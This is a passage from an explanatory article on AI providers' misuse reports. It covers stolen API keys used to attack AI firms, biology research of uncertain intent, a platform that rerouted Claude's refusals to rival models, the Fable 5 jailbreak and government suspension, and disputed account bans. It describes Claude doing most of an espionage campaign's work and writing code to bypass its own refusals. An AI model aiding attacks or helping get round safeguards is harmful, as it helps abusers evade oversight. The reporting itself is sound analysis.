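A third group automated the switch. It tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its keys and then began sending its own attacks through them. Over four days it attacked about 30 AI companies, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Anthropic stresses that in the cases it describes, thieves took the keys from customers' systems, never from its own. That is reassuring about Anthropic's security, but it means the provider's defences depend partly on how carefully thousands of other companies store their keys.

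### Biology research with uncertain intent

In the September 2026 report, Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, along with most technical details.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Although the classifier blocked every related exchange, Anthropic's staff investigated because the application looked civilian but the work was to take place at a military institute.

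They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention service, which hid the content. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then had Claude write much of the code for a new version of the rerouting, which the developer described as a fix for excessive refusals.

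In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weak ones. Anthropic judges that Claude gave mainly clerical help. That is plausible for those models, but the company is assessing its own product.

The other three cases went largely unblocked. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed the request because the research aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these projects fell outside that purpose.

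Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It says it closed the venom and toxin researchers' accounts because it bans use from unsupported regions. A provider can establish a customer's location much more easily than their intent.

A CNN story carried by Scripps News made the findings sound firmer than Anthropic had. It said Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic described most of the 35 as ordinary civilian science and said some had notable potential for harm.

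### Checking the companies' claims

The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic's report contained more claims "that cannot be verified". The complaint is largely true of what happened inside Claude, because people outside Anthropic can't read the conversations to check whether Claude did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign.

Other parts are easier to check. Anthropic published internet addresses and domain names from several cases, which other companies can compare with their own records. It says that Microsoft independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that a Russian espionage group planned and ran with Claude's help. Such overlap is evidence that an operation existed, but not of how much an AI model contributed to it.

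The companies have some good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic says that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose people to harm when it can't say they did anything wrong. In the dating case, it told Apple and Google how the apps evaded review but didn't publish the details. Publishing working prompts would also help other abusers. But withholding details also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given case.

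A company's admissions against its own interest deserve more trust than claims that favor it. Anthropic gains little by reporting that Claude complied after a second prompt or that a banned operator returned within days. Its statement that the stronger classifiers robustly guard the areas they cover is less convincing, because Anthropic built the classifiers and counts only the attempts it noticed.

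The two companies also read their evidence differently. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that abusers were using AI to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. A month later, Anthropic called the espionage campaign a "fundamental shift". They may have been describing much the same thing, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. The change was that a few people could run more of these tools at once.

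Each company sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, as the life-science platform did. If Claude refuses a request and a rival model accepts it, Anthropic still records the refusal as a success.

### The jailbreak behind the June 2026 suspension

The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The government and Anthropic agree that a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the order, but disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

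Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June to say its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the written order, which came after 5 p.m.

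The government blames Anthropic. Trump adviser David Sacks said that the administration warned the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relayed a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion.

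Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said the technique essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5.

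Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't an entirely independent reviewer. Amazon said it doesn't share details of such discussions with governments.

Fable 5 did something that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic calls the request a borderline case that fell within its safety margin. Nobody has publicly shown that the technique unlocked a wide range of harmful tasks, as a jailbreak template would. The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on severity, although most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests.

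Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that a single safety filter aimed at Amazon's technique ended the standoff, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5 partly to study jailbreaks and shut down successful ones. In this case, researchers at another company found the technique within two days of the release and took it to the government.

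### Disputed bans and refused security work

Such fixes inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A weaker model may therefore handle one of the steps in the middle of an agent's long task.

Losing an account affects a user more than having a request refused. In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j (also the name of the software that contained the Log4Shell flaw) reported that OpenAI had disabled the researcher's ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, log4j had earlier posted about taking administrator control of a 2025 Samsung television to learn what data it collected. The researcher denies using OpenAI's services to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

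By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed what activity led to the flag, which may have been unrelated to the television project. A classifier could have wrongly flagged ordinary questions about security, or the account could contain something that log4j hasn't mentioned. OpenAI could settle the question from its logs, but it may reasonably decline to discuss one person's account in public. Without OpenAI's explanation, the case shows that a researcher can lose an account and dispute the reason, but not how often OpenAI gets such decisions wrong.

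Someone in this position can appeal, but Kiến Thức reports that the providers haven't published a common time limit for answering. It also warns against opening a new account in the meantime, because that may break the rules and harm the appeal. A chatbot user can't access old conversations while waiting for a slow appeal. If a provider wrongly closed the furniture shop's API account, its phone agent would stop answering customers until someone reviewed the case.

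Moussouris argues that defence won't keep up with attack unless every model can help defenders find vulnerabilities. The companies' main answer is to give access to vetted users. After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that "trusted user programs" were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

Anthropic wants such programmes to rely on signals about the account and the institution behind it. This should work well for a hospital laboratory or an established security company, but less well for a researcher like log4j, who seems to work alone and have no employer to vouch for them. An institution's name can also mislead, as the chikungunya application showed. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne where people who want to test the safeguards can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.
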